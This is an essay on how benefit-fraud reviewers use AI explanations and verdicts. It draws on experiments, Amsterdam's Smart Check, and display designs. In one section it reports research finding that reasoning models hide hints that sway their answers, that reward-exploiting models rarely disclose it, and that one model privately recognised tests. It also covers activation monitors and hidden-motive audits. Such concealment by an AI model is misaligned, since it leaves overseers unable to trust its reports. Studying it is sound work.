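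All eight judges at first took the changes as real. Some thought the defendant had a new pending charge and wanted to know what it was. When they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them, because nothing about the defendant was different. The researchers gave the last four judges more training, and nearly all of them could explain the counterfactuals correctly, but they still didn't use them. Only one judge described how the counterfactuals might help. This judge would start to ask questions about the tool if one small change moved the recommendation a long way.

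The researchers think legal training explains the confusion. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not what would have happened if the defendant's record had been different.

The judges also had doubts about the tool itself. One thought a score of 2 out of 6 for new criminal activity made no sense for a young defendant with no previous record. The researchers say the score was probably higher because younger defendants are more likely to be arrested again. The judge had mistaken a statistical pattern for a factual error. Another judge considered the tool worthless for domestic violence cases and said that colleagues spent little time on it.

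The study shows that a correct explanation can fail because it answers a question the reviewer isn't asking. "With £200 less in deposits, this claim would not have been flagged" might confuse Dana's reviewer in the same way, because the reviewer has to find out where the £550 came from. With only eight judges and invented defendants, the study can't show how common the judges' reactions are. It also can't show that the judges were wrong to ignore the explanations, since nobody knows what invented defendants would have done.

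Reviewers may also reject a verdict because the reason for it seems unfair. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant information. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers overrode an AI's most profitable recommendations more often when they learned that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers.

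Some of these overrides are justified. A Dutch reviewer who learned that citizenship had raised a family's score would have had good reason to object, even if the indicator had predicted paperwork mistakes. But it would be a mistake to discard the other reasons for the flag as well. If Dana's screen lists "new address" beside the deposit, a reviewer who thinks it absurd to suspect people for moving house may dismiss the whole flag and not ask about the deposit.

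### When more agreement is not bias

Supporters of explanations can fairly object that agreeing with a system more often isn't a bias if the system is usually right. A good explanation should persuade reviewers to accept correct verdicts they would otherwise reject. In the MIT Solve experiment, showing the verdict without an explanation raised agreement by 19 points and improved decisions, so much of that added agreement was probably justified.

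Researchers can distinguish the two by measuring agreement separately for verdicts that are right and verdicts that are wrong. If an explanation makes people accept more of the right ones without accepting more of the wrong ones, it is helping them tell the difference. If acceptance of both rises equally, the explanation has only made them more compliant. (Where people already accept nearly every correct verdict there is little room for improvement, so the comparison has to allow for that.)

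Overall accuracy isn't a good substitute for this test, because it depends on how often the system is right. An explanation that makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any verdict raises accuracy by 5 points when 75% of verdicts are right, but would lower it by 7 points in Dana's queue.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three groups also saw the model's written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

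People followed predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but they were no more accurate. Those who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot mistakes. Explanations made people at least as much more likely to accept wrong predictions as right ones. People agreed with the prediction less often when the explanation was extremely persuasive in style than when it was neutral, perhaps because they found that style unconvincing, and it also slowed them down.

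The researchers had not planned the comparison of right and wrong predictions, and the participants had no special knowledge of the tasks. A caseworker who knows the rules might be harder to mislead. Even so, the result is what one would expect if the explanations mainly persuaded people instead of informing them.

An agency could run the same test on its own reviewers, but only with cases whose correct answer it knows from another source. If it treated the reviewers' own decisions as the correct answers, the model would look more accurate when a rationale led reviewers to refuse honest claimants.

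## Is the reason shown the reason the system acted on?

According to the rationale on Dana's claim, she declared £900 and received £1,450. Both figures are correct, and a reviewer can confirm them in a minute. But the gap may not have affected her score. The system might have flagged her for moving house, and a language model might then have written a sensible paragraph about her bank statement. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the system's output. Whether a reviewer can rely on an explanation being faithful depends mostly on how the system generates it.

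### Rules and sums

Suppose an agency flags any claim where a month's deposits exceed declared wages by more than £300. Dana's exceed them by £550, so the rule flags her. The label "deposits £550 above declared wages, limit £300" is faithful because it states what caused the flag, and the reviewer can work out from it what would have prevented the flag. The label doesn't show that the rule is sensible or that the data are right. If the bank feed had counted one deposit twice, the rule would still have flagged her and the label would still be faithful. The label would stop being faithful if the agency shortened it to "possible undeclared income", which replaces what the rule measured with a guess about what it means.

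A model with many inputs can keep much of this clarity if it only adds their contributions together. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input, which converts the input's value into points. Some versions also give points for pairs of inputs. The model adds all the points to a starting value to get a total in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), which a fixed formula converts into a score between 0 and 1.

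Amsterdam built a model of this type to screen welfare applications. Its threshold was 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Here is how such a model might score an invented applicant.

| Part of the score | Points (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.5 |
| Has received benefits before | +1.2 |
| Several addresses on file | +0.8 |
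| Few assets | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.3 |

Score = 1 / (1 + e^−0.3) = 0.57

The applicant is just over the threshold, which is 0.24 in log-odds. Without the points for addresses, the total would be −0.5 and the score 0.38, so the addresses were decisive, as was the earlier spell on benefits. A reviewer who sees the four numbers has seen the model's whole calculation for this application.

That precision is easily lost when the points are converted to probabilities. The points add up in log-odds but not in probability, so the effect of each one on the probability depends on the order in which they are added. If the addresses are added last, they raise the score from 0.38 to 0.57, or about 20 percentage points. If they are added first, right after the starting value, they raise it from 0.18 to 0.33, or 15 points. A designer who shows "+20%" because log-odds seem too hard to read has therefore chosen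 one of several possible orders.

The sum also doesn't show why training assigned the points as it did. If people with several addresses have usually claimed benefits before, the model could make nearly the same predictions whether training put most of the points on addresses or on previous claims. If most of them went to addresses, the sum would accurately describe the model's arithmetic, but it wouldn't show that addresses matter more than previous claims among real applicants.

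### Splitting a score that has no parts

Many models don't simply add up a separate contribution from each input. In a model made of thousands of decision trees, the effect of a new address can depend on the claimant's age, rent and payment history, so the model contains no single number for that effect. Feature attribution methods calculate one afterwards. SHAP, which produced the explanations shown to the fraud analysts and students in the earlier experiments, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

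Call the set of inputs *N* and let *n* be how many there are. Let *v(S)* be the score one would expect for a claimant knowing only the inputs in a smaller set *S*. The contribution of input *i* is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In words: reveal the inputs one at a time, note how far the expected score moves when *i* appears, do this for every possible order and take the average. The contributions always add up to the gap between the claimant's score and the average score. Dana's factors have this form, with a starting value of 0.04 and contributions of 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03 making 0.31.

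The attribution supports a weaker claim than the additive model does. It divides the score fairly under one definition of fairness and relative to one average. If the agency compared Dana with other part-time workers instead of all claimants, the starting value and the contributions could all change, even though Dana and the model stayed the same.

Correlated inputs cause a deeper problem, because "the score one would expect" can then mean two things. For example, a model might start everyone at 0.10, add 0.40 if the claimant's identity number is recent, and ignore nationality. Suppose a fifth of claimants are foreign nationals, and all of them, but no other claimants, have recent numbers. The average score is then 0.18. A foreign national scores 0.50, so the difference to divide between the two inputs is 0.32.

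| How the method fills in an input it has not yet revealed | Recent identity number | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Draws it at random from all claimants | 0.32 | 0 |
| Draws it from claimants who match what is already revealed | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With random draws, revealing that the claimant is foreign does not change the expected score, because the method still fills in the identity number from the whole population. With matching draws, revealing nationality also determines the identity number, so the expected score rises to 0.50. Whichever input is revealed first is credited with the full 0.32 increase, so each gets half when averaged over the two possible orders.

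The arithmetic in both rows is correct. The first row shows a reviewer which input the model reads, but not that the extra points fall only on foreigners. The second shows that link by attributing half the flag to something the model never uses. Another weakness of the first method is that it scores people who don't exist, such as foreign nationals with old identity numbers. A complicated model may behave erratically on such cases because its training data contained none, which would make the attributions erratic too.

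The Dutch childcare model had a similar pair of inputs, citizenship and the age of the citizen service number. A screen of attributions might have shown reviewers a modest figure for each, or a large figure for one and almost nothing for the other, depending on a choice by the software's designers that the reviewers had never heard of.

### What language models leave out

A language model writes one word at a time, each based on the text so far. If it gives a verdict such as "high risk" first, the rationale continues from text that already contains that verdict, and nothing makes the rationale describe the computation that produced the verdict. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is more likely to reflect the actual reason because the answer can depend on it, but it can still omit something that drove the answer.

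To test for omissions in a model's written reasoning, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 academic questions and six kinds of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. The rate was much lower for some kinds of hint than for others, at 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and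 53.9% for hints that appealed to the tendency to agree with the user.

Young took the hints from a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young also cites two other results from that experiment that count against judging a rationale by how thorough it looks. Reasoning that left out the use of a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. And when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they relied on them more but still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

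Young's most relevant finding for reviewers is probably that a keyword search found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgment. Another explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Keywords are also a crude measure, since a model may mention a hint only to dismiss it. Still, an agency that shows its reviewers a short closing paragraph is showing them the part of the output where the real influence is least likely to appear.

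I would not apply these percentages to a benefits queue, because exam questions with planted hints are very different from claim files. The percentages are also unstable even on the same data.

Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the hints that invited agreement with the user, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance (κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test also covers only one planted cue, so even if a model's explanations disclose nearly every hint, they may leave out other things.

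The equivalent in Dana's file could be an old note: "Referred to fraud team, 2023. No further action." A language model reads the note and returns "high risk", but writes a paragraph about the £550 instead.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives both examples to explain why Anthropic's researchers now put more effort into directly monitoring a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output.

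One tool turns those numbers into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards both for a close match:

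Share of variation recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

A value of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation, and a value of 1 matches the activation exactly. The finished tools reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions miss a good part of what the activations contain. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. Training the copies on ordinary summaries first keeps the text readable.

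The researchers have some evidence that the descriptions capture real causes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested the model would rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the difference back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. About half the time, the new rhyme fitted the mouse. In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was Russian, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers.

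The tool also picks up things that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code. The tool's descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude had recognised the situation as a test, although its written reasoning never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations.

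The tool's descriptions sometimes include false details. Given a text about a royal dynasty, it may name a king whom the text never mentions. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads. In one trial, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

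*LatentQA* describes a decoder that answers open-ended questions about a model's activations, so an auditor could ask about nationality directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results from a simpler technique that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

According to Lindsey, the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. In May 2026, Anthropic considered the tool that describes activations in words too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. It would suit a benefits reviewer like Dana even less, because its description would be one more fluent paragraph that Dana couldn't check. It would be more useful to the staff who maintain the system. If descriptions from hundreds of flags kept mentioning nationality when the rationales never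 did, the staff could change the nationality on copies of those claims and see whether the verdicts changed.

### Checking the wrong ground

Suppose the old fraud referral produced the system's verdict on Dana, but the rationale names only the £550 deposit. The reviewer opens the bank statement, finds the deposit, considers it suspicious and refuses the claim. The reviewer has done what the agency asked, but nobody has examined the referral. If the screen had given no reason, the reviewer might well have missed the referral's influence too, but would have known that the system's reason was still unknown. Instead, the agency's records show that a person checked and confirmed the stated reason. After a thousand such cases, the records will show a thousand confirmed suspicions of undeclared income, which will give nobody a reason to look at old referrals.

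An unfaithful reason can also lead a careful reviewer to count the same fact twice. Suppose instead that the deposit did drive the score, but the rationale mentions only Dana's new address. A reviewer who trusts the rationale will treat the deposit as new evidence, while one who is shown no reason can allow that the score may already include it.

Taken alone, Dana's claim merits a question if £550 is missing from the form, however the system came to flag it. But the system doesn't flag other claimants who have similar deposits and no old referral. People whom the fraud team has already cleared would therefore face repeated checks, each with a respectable reason attached. The Dutch reviews showed that a strict reviewer can find something wrong in a great many files.

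Reviewers are unlikely to notice the problem from the screen, since the fake factors did little to change the fraud analysts' decisions. But the agency can test a reason without access to the model's internal workings by deleting the £550 deposit from a copy of the claim and running it again. If the verdict is still "high risk", the deposit wasn't necessary for it. The deposit may still have played a part, because it and the old referral might each be enough alone. To check, staff would have to remove each of them separately and then both together.

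### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems by choosing a model whose reasons would be faithful. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check to take over the first screening of welfare applications. It was meant to send fewer people to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the team trained an explainable boosting machine on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age.

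Age was missing because the city's Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates, had objected to it. After the city presented the model's inputs, the council argued that treating someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. According to the project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the developers then removed potentially discriminatory inputs. An explanation that listed age could have accurately described how the model calculated each score, and including age might have improved the predictions. The council could reject age as a ground for suspicion only because it could see that the model used it. However, the council's members were advising on a list of inputs rather than reviewing individual cases, and the city continued the project despite their request to abandon it.

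The visible inputs didn't reveal who would bear the model's mistakes. Lighthouse Reports obtained the following results for the city's original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. But reviewers see only flagged applications, and among those, the flags were correct slightly more often for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. So even if the screen accurately showed why the system flagged each case, a reviewer would have had no cause for concern.

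The city found the bias by comparing results across groups, and corrected it by weighting past cases in training according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality. It then tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time the bias ran the other way, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both versions could have shown an exact sum for every applicant.

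Accounts of the pilot's other results conflict. The journalists found that the model flagged more people than the old process and was no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. The city's final evaluation, as openresearch.amsterdam summarises it, found that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, but the evaluation could not establish whether the model discriminated. The sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model. Pulitzer Center says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced them, so the city could not compare the two directly. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. Screening went back to caseworkers, who don't provide a list of points when they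 flag an application and who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The pilot could have shown whether faithful reasons help reviewers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, says the tool made clear which data had led to a flag. One employee then checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias. But neither the city's published summaries nor the journalists' accounts report what employees saw on the screen, or whether the explanations changed any of their decisions.

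A faithful sum could have misled them in at least one way. More than half of the training cases carried the label "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such a mix will tend to give scores that are too high. If 7% is the true share, the correction is to subtract about 2.6 from the log-odds:

0.3 − 2.6 = −2.3, which is a score of 0.09

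The invented applicant's 57% is really about 9%, even though every line of the sum accurately describes what the model did. Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the pilot's threshold was probably too low.

In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (2026), Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues reached a similar view of an opaque fraud model that another part of the Dutch welfare system had used. They identified five types of hazard and judged that several major ones would have remained even if the model had been interpretable.

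A reviewer who saw the sum on the screen could still have helped the invented applicant. The two largest entries are an earlier spell on benefits and several addresses, which would fit someone who has lost two jobs and moved to cheaper rooms each time. The reviewer could have decided that neither was a reason to demand bank statements, closed the case and recorded why. A reviewer shown only "worth investigating" would have had to search the application for whatever led the model to flag it.

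## What should a reviewer see, and in what order?

An agency can tell reviewers that the system was unsure without telling them which way it leaned. It can also withhold the system's verdict until reviewers have formed their own view, or point to a line on a bank statement without interpreting it. Experiments on these designs suggest that facts reviewers can check are safer to show early than verdicts. But the safer designs often take longer, and reviewers tend to like them less.

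### A notice without a verdict

Bondi and colleagues ran the most direct test, using their system for wildlife photographs. They asked 198 online participants to look for animals in 80 photographs each, all of which the system had deferred on. Some photographs came with a notice that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction (such as "no animal present"), some with both and some with neither. They chose the photographs so that the model was right about half of them.

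| What people saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| The deferral notice | 61.9% |
| The prediction | about 56.5% |
| The notice and the prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from averages in the paper. Overall, people were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the prediction and 60.2% when they didn't. The researchers think the notice helped because people realised the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but to check this they would need data on how long people took.

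They say the prediction did harm because people and the model tend to make mistakes on the same photographs. Without the prediction, people were right about 66.3% of the photographs the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. When the model was right, many people already agreed with it, so the prediction could correct fewer answers. When it was wrong, people were mostly guessing and were easier to sway. Seeing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, when the model was wrong.

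If those two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only where the model was right about more than 63% of the cases it deferred (8.7 ÷ 13.8). The model was right about 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, so showing the prediction would still have done slight harm. Participants may also have trusted the model too much, because it was right about nine of the ten examples they had practised on.

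Bondi and colleagues warn that the same pattern is unlikely to hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two experts who had worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same test, and the notice helped both of them, but their other results differed. The explanation probably applies more widely than the numbers. A claim that is hard for the model because the form and the bank feed disagree may well be hard for the reviewer too, and an unsure reviewer is the most likely to follow a bad hint. An agency could therefore write "The system could not decide this claim" and leave out which way the system leaned.

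### Judging first and seeing the verdict afterwards

Another approach is to show the system's verdict only after the reviewer has recorded a view. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers and confidence scores from the start. The other eight gave their own answers first, and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

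When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The difference was clearest around the AI's threshold of 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20% of findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%.

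Judging first weakened the AI's influence, but mostly because the radiologists then ignored it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. This helped them when the AI was wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, they answered correctly 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone scored 94%. The experiment had too few radiologists to detect a small difference.

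Judging first took no extra time, as both groups spent a little over three minutes on each X-ray on average. But the radiologists who judged first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were much less likely to feel that it made them faster.

The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it did harm. Ignoring the verdict would do less harm in Dana's queue, where most flags are wrong. It would be worse if a reviewer were equally reluctant to reconsider after seeing new facts. Suppose the reviewer approves a request for an advance and then learns that 39 other requests name the same bank account. That fact should change the decision, so the reviewer needs to see it before deciding. The radiologists received only an opinion on an X-ray they had already studied, so they may have had less reason to change their minds.

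### Making reviewers stop and think

Judging first is one of several cognitive forcing techniques, which interrupt a quick decision to make people think about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples from medicine and aviation, such as checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

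Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such techniques on 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion immediately. Others first had to click, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds.

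| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Worker picked the same one | Worker picked the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and reasons shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing (three techniques) | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but the workers still did much worse than people without AI on meals where the AI was wrong. Across all the meals, they picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, so forcing helped only when the AI was wrong. The three techniques did not differ significantly from one another.

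Workers found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do better on cases the AI got wrong when they used designs they liked and trusted less, so an agency that chose its screen by staff preference might pick the wrong one. People who enjoy mental effort gained more than others from the forcing designs on the full task, which also involved choosing the best replacement. The experiment did not compare how long workers took to decide. But a 30-second wait on each of the 5,850 claims in Dana's queue would add about 49 hours to the 585 hours reviewers already work on them, unless reviewers used the wait to read the file.

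### Evidence for and against

A pause doesn't help much if the reviewer then reads only the case against the claimant. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer and doesn't have to recommend one. In Miller's example, a doctor examines a patient's skin, and the software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. The doctor picks one to explore, a common skin cancer, and the screen lists the signs that support it, such as scarring and occasional bleeding, and the signs against it, such as itchiness and a recent change of colour. The doctor can then explore the other two in the same way.

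Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every explanation did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a theory and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that it is fine for Dana's reviewer to suspect a second job, as long as the screen makes it easy to find facts that don't fit.

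The evidence can come with numbers. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence:

Weight of a fact = log (chance of the fact if the theory is true ÷ chance of the fact if it is false)

A fact's weight is positive if it supports the theory and negative if it counts against it. In Dana's agency, an unexplained deposit triples the odds of a violation, so its weight is log 3, or 1.1. Suppose that among claims with such a deposit, the sender has the claimant's surname in 5% of the bad claims and 30% of the honest ones. The weight of the shared surname is then log (5 ÷ 30), or −1.8. Together the two facts have a weight of −0.7, which halves the odds of a violation, whereas a screen that listed only the deposit would make a violation seem more likely.

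Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Agreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence on it | 74% | 82% |
| The same evidence without the answer | 54% | 59% |
| The evidence on all three prices, without the answer | 53% | 76% |

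People who saw the evidence on all three prices were best at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. All three groups took about 18 minutes. The middle row shows the risk for an agency that hides the score but still lists the reasons for a flag. Without the answer, people agreed with the AI less often, but the drop was almost as large when it was right as when it was wrong. Many found it hard to tell what the evidence was supposed to show and relied on their own knowledge instead.

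Evidence on every option can still mislead. In a follow-up, the evidence about one house strongly favored the wrong price, and everyone who saw it chose that price. In Dana's case, if the file omitted the sender's name, most of the evidence might point to a second job.

The benefit also disappeared in another experiment. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. Those in the evaluative AI group could click separate buttons to see evidence for and against a high income. Their estimates were no better than those of people without AI, and they took about 52 seconds per case instead of 41. Only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round.

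Several differences could explain the conflicting results. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically and used six facts about each house, whereas Kornowicz made people click to see it and used 20 facts about each person. The AI was also right about three-quarters of the people but only half of the houses, so resisting it helped more in the housing experiment. For a benefits queue, it seems sensible to display a few facts on both sides without waiting for a busy reviewer to ask.

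Miller thinks recommendations may still be the best choice for high-volume decisions, and he expects his approach to take more effort. Reviewing benefit claims is high-volume work, but each decision matters a great deal to the claimant, so it isn't clear which approach suits it better.

Showing reviewers several possible answers is not enough by itself. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments from 416 people on nearly 4,000 test questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. In one version, people saw up to three possible answers from a model, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's confidence. On questions the model got wrong when it worked alone, majority votes were right 36.7% of the time among people without help and 20.6% among people who saw the list. Another method, which split each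 question into smaller ones and often filled in the answers, had a similar result. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove the assistance caused the drop, but a list of well-argued answers seems to offer reviewers little protection when the model favors a wrong one.

### Sources instead of arguments

Fact-checking experiments separate evidence from argument more cleanly, because people can read the original sources without the AI's account of them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to each judge whether 20 difficult claims were true, using one kind of help. Some read ten Wikipedia paragraphs, while others read an explanation ChatGPT wrote from the same paragraphs.

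| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Average time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minute |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 minutes |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

People were about equally accurate with the paragraphs (73%) and the explanation (74%), and the explanation saved a minute and a half. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, but when it was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Showing people both the paragraphs and the explanation took the most time and did not clearly fix this. An agency that puts a rationale above the bank statement therefore can't assume that reviewers will use the statement to catch a wrong rationale.

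Reading ChatGPT's arguments for both sides protected people from its mistakes, but it also took away much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. ChatGPT sometimes invented facts to support the weaker side. For example, it ranked a baseball manager third for career wins when arguing that a claim was true, and fifth when arguing that it was false. A benefits screen that asked a language model to argue for and against Dana could have the same problem, and its arguments would be harder to check than a list of facts from her file.

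The model in that experiment is now old, but a larger, more recent experiment at Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. It was part of research on amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise other AI systems. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI that searches the web to check sentences written by Google's Gemini. It judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 it was least confident about. Such a system would defer those cases to people.

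The researchers gave ten groups of people different parts of the AI's output. On those 280 sentences, people without help were right 69.3% of the time. People who saw only the search results and the quotations the AI had selected from them were right 73.3% of the time, and this was the only display that significantly improved accuracy. When the AI was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them, so the quotations did no measurable harm.

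People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 85%, but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Seeing two AI-written cases for opposite answers made no difference either way, possibly because people ignored them. With or without help, people checked about 14 sentences an hour.

The researchers later ran another round with the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made people less accurate. A display that helps new caseworkers might therefore slow down or mislead experienced ones, so an agency would need to repeat its tests as staff gain experience.

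### Time, authority and attention

A display helps reviewers only if they have time to use it. If reading the evidence properly takes eight minutes per claim instead of six, Dana's queue needs 780 hours of work instead of 585. The same staff would get through only about 4,390 of the 5,850 claims. The agency would have to hire more people, flag fewer claims or make claimants wait. Otherwise, reviewers would probably skip the evidence and go back to relying on the score.

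Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. The Allegheny hotline staff, who needed a supervisor's approval to override the "mandatory" label, investigated most of the calls that were given the label by mistake. Even a little extra work can discourage overrides. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. In Dana's queue, a rule like that would make the right decision more work for more than five in six claims. An agency could avoid this by asking for a one-sentence explanation whether the reviewer pays or refuses.

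Reviewers find it hardest to stay attentive when the system is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. An organisation may then accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps staff alert. This fits the effort-and-reward account of checking. If the share of wrong verdicts falls from 10% to 1%, each error caught must be worth ten times as much to justify the same effort.

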